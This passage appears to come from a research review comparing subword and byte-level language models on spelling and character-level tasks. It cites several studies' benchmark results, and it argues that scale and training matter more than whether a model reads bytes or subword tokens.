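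The subword models' own results avoid these confounds. At every size, they spelled at least 99% of random strings correctly, but they spelled only 51.7% of real words correctly at 200 million parameters and 81.8% at 3 billion. Tokenizers usually cut random strings into very short pieces, so the models could clearly do the task, but they often failed when a token held a whole word. Spelling requires no counting, and the models could write one letter per forward pass. This is good evidence that small models either don't learn many spellings from ordinary text or can't retrieve them even after practice, and that the problem shrinks as models get larger.

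#### Larger models

At about 7 billion parameters, byte input has no clear advantage in comparisons between published models. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) tested three byte-level models that scored between 50.8% and 54.2% on CUTE, while the subword model Olmo 3 scored 56.9%. They suggest that training on more text made up for Olmo 3's use of subword tokens.

Minixhofer and colleagues then converted Olmo 3 into a byte-level model, Bolmo, with additional training that included letter tasks. Bolmo scored 78.6%. Their comparison model was Olmo 3 with the same amount of additional training on the same data, and Edman and Fraser report a score of 72.9% for the equivalent subword model. On these figures, about 16 of the 22 points gained came from the training and fewer than 6 from the switch to bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues conclude that scale drives character understanding,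 but that this understanding emerges sooner in byte-level models.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TASE*, also improved a subword model, Qwen2.5-14B, on several token and character tasks by training it on generated examples. They still treat other models' failures on such tasks as strong support for "tokenizer blindness", the idea that subword models cannot handle these tasks because they lack direct access to characters. But their own model improved with the same tokenizer, so the failures alone can't establish tokenizer blindness.

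Byte input helps with some letter tasks much more than others. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a subword model with 7.5 billion parameters spelled 91.5% of words correctly, compared with 97.3% for a byte-level model. But both models rarely succeeded at inserting letters (9.6% and 7.8%) or swapping them (1.6% and 1.9%). They were also poor at inserting and swapping whole words, so most of the difficulty seems to come from the editing.

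*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model to bytes. The model's CUTE score rose from 75.2% to 84.0% without written reasoning, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% with it. Reasoning improved the original model's score more than the conversion did, which suggests that the original model already had much of the letter information but could not use it well when it answered directly.

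On Chinese tasks that involved counting characters, finding them by position and reversing their order, the original model scored between 6% and 23% without written reasoning, and the converted model scored between 25% and 37%. The standard encoding uses three bytes for most Chinese characters, so the converted model still had to group bytes into characters before it could count them.
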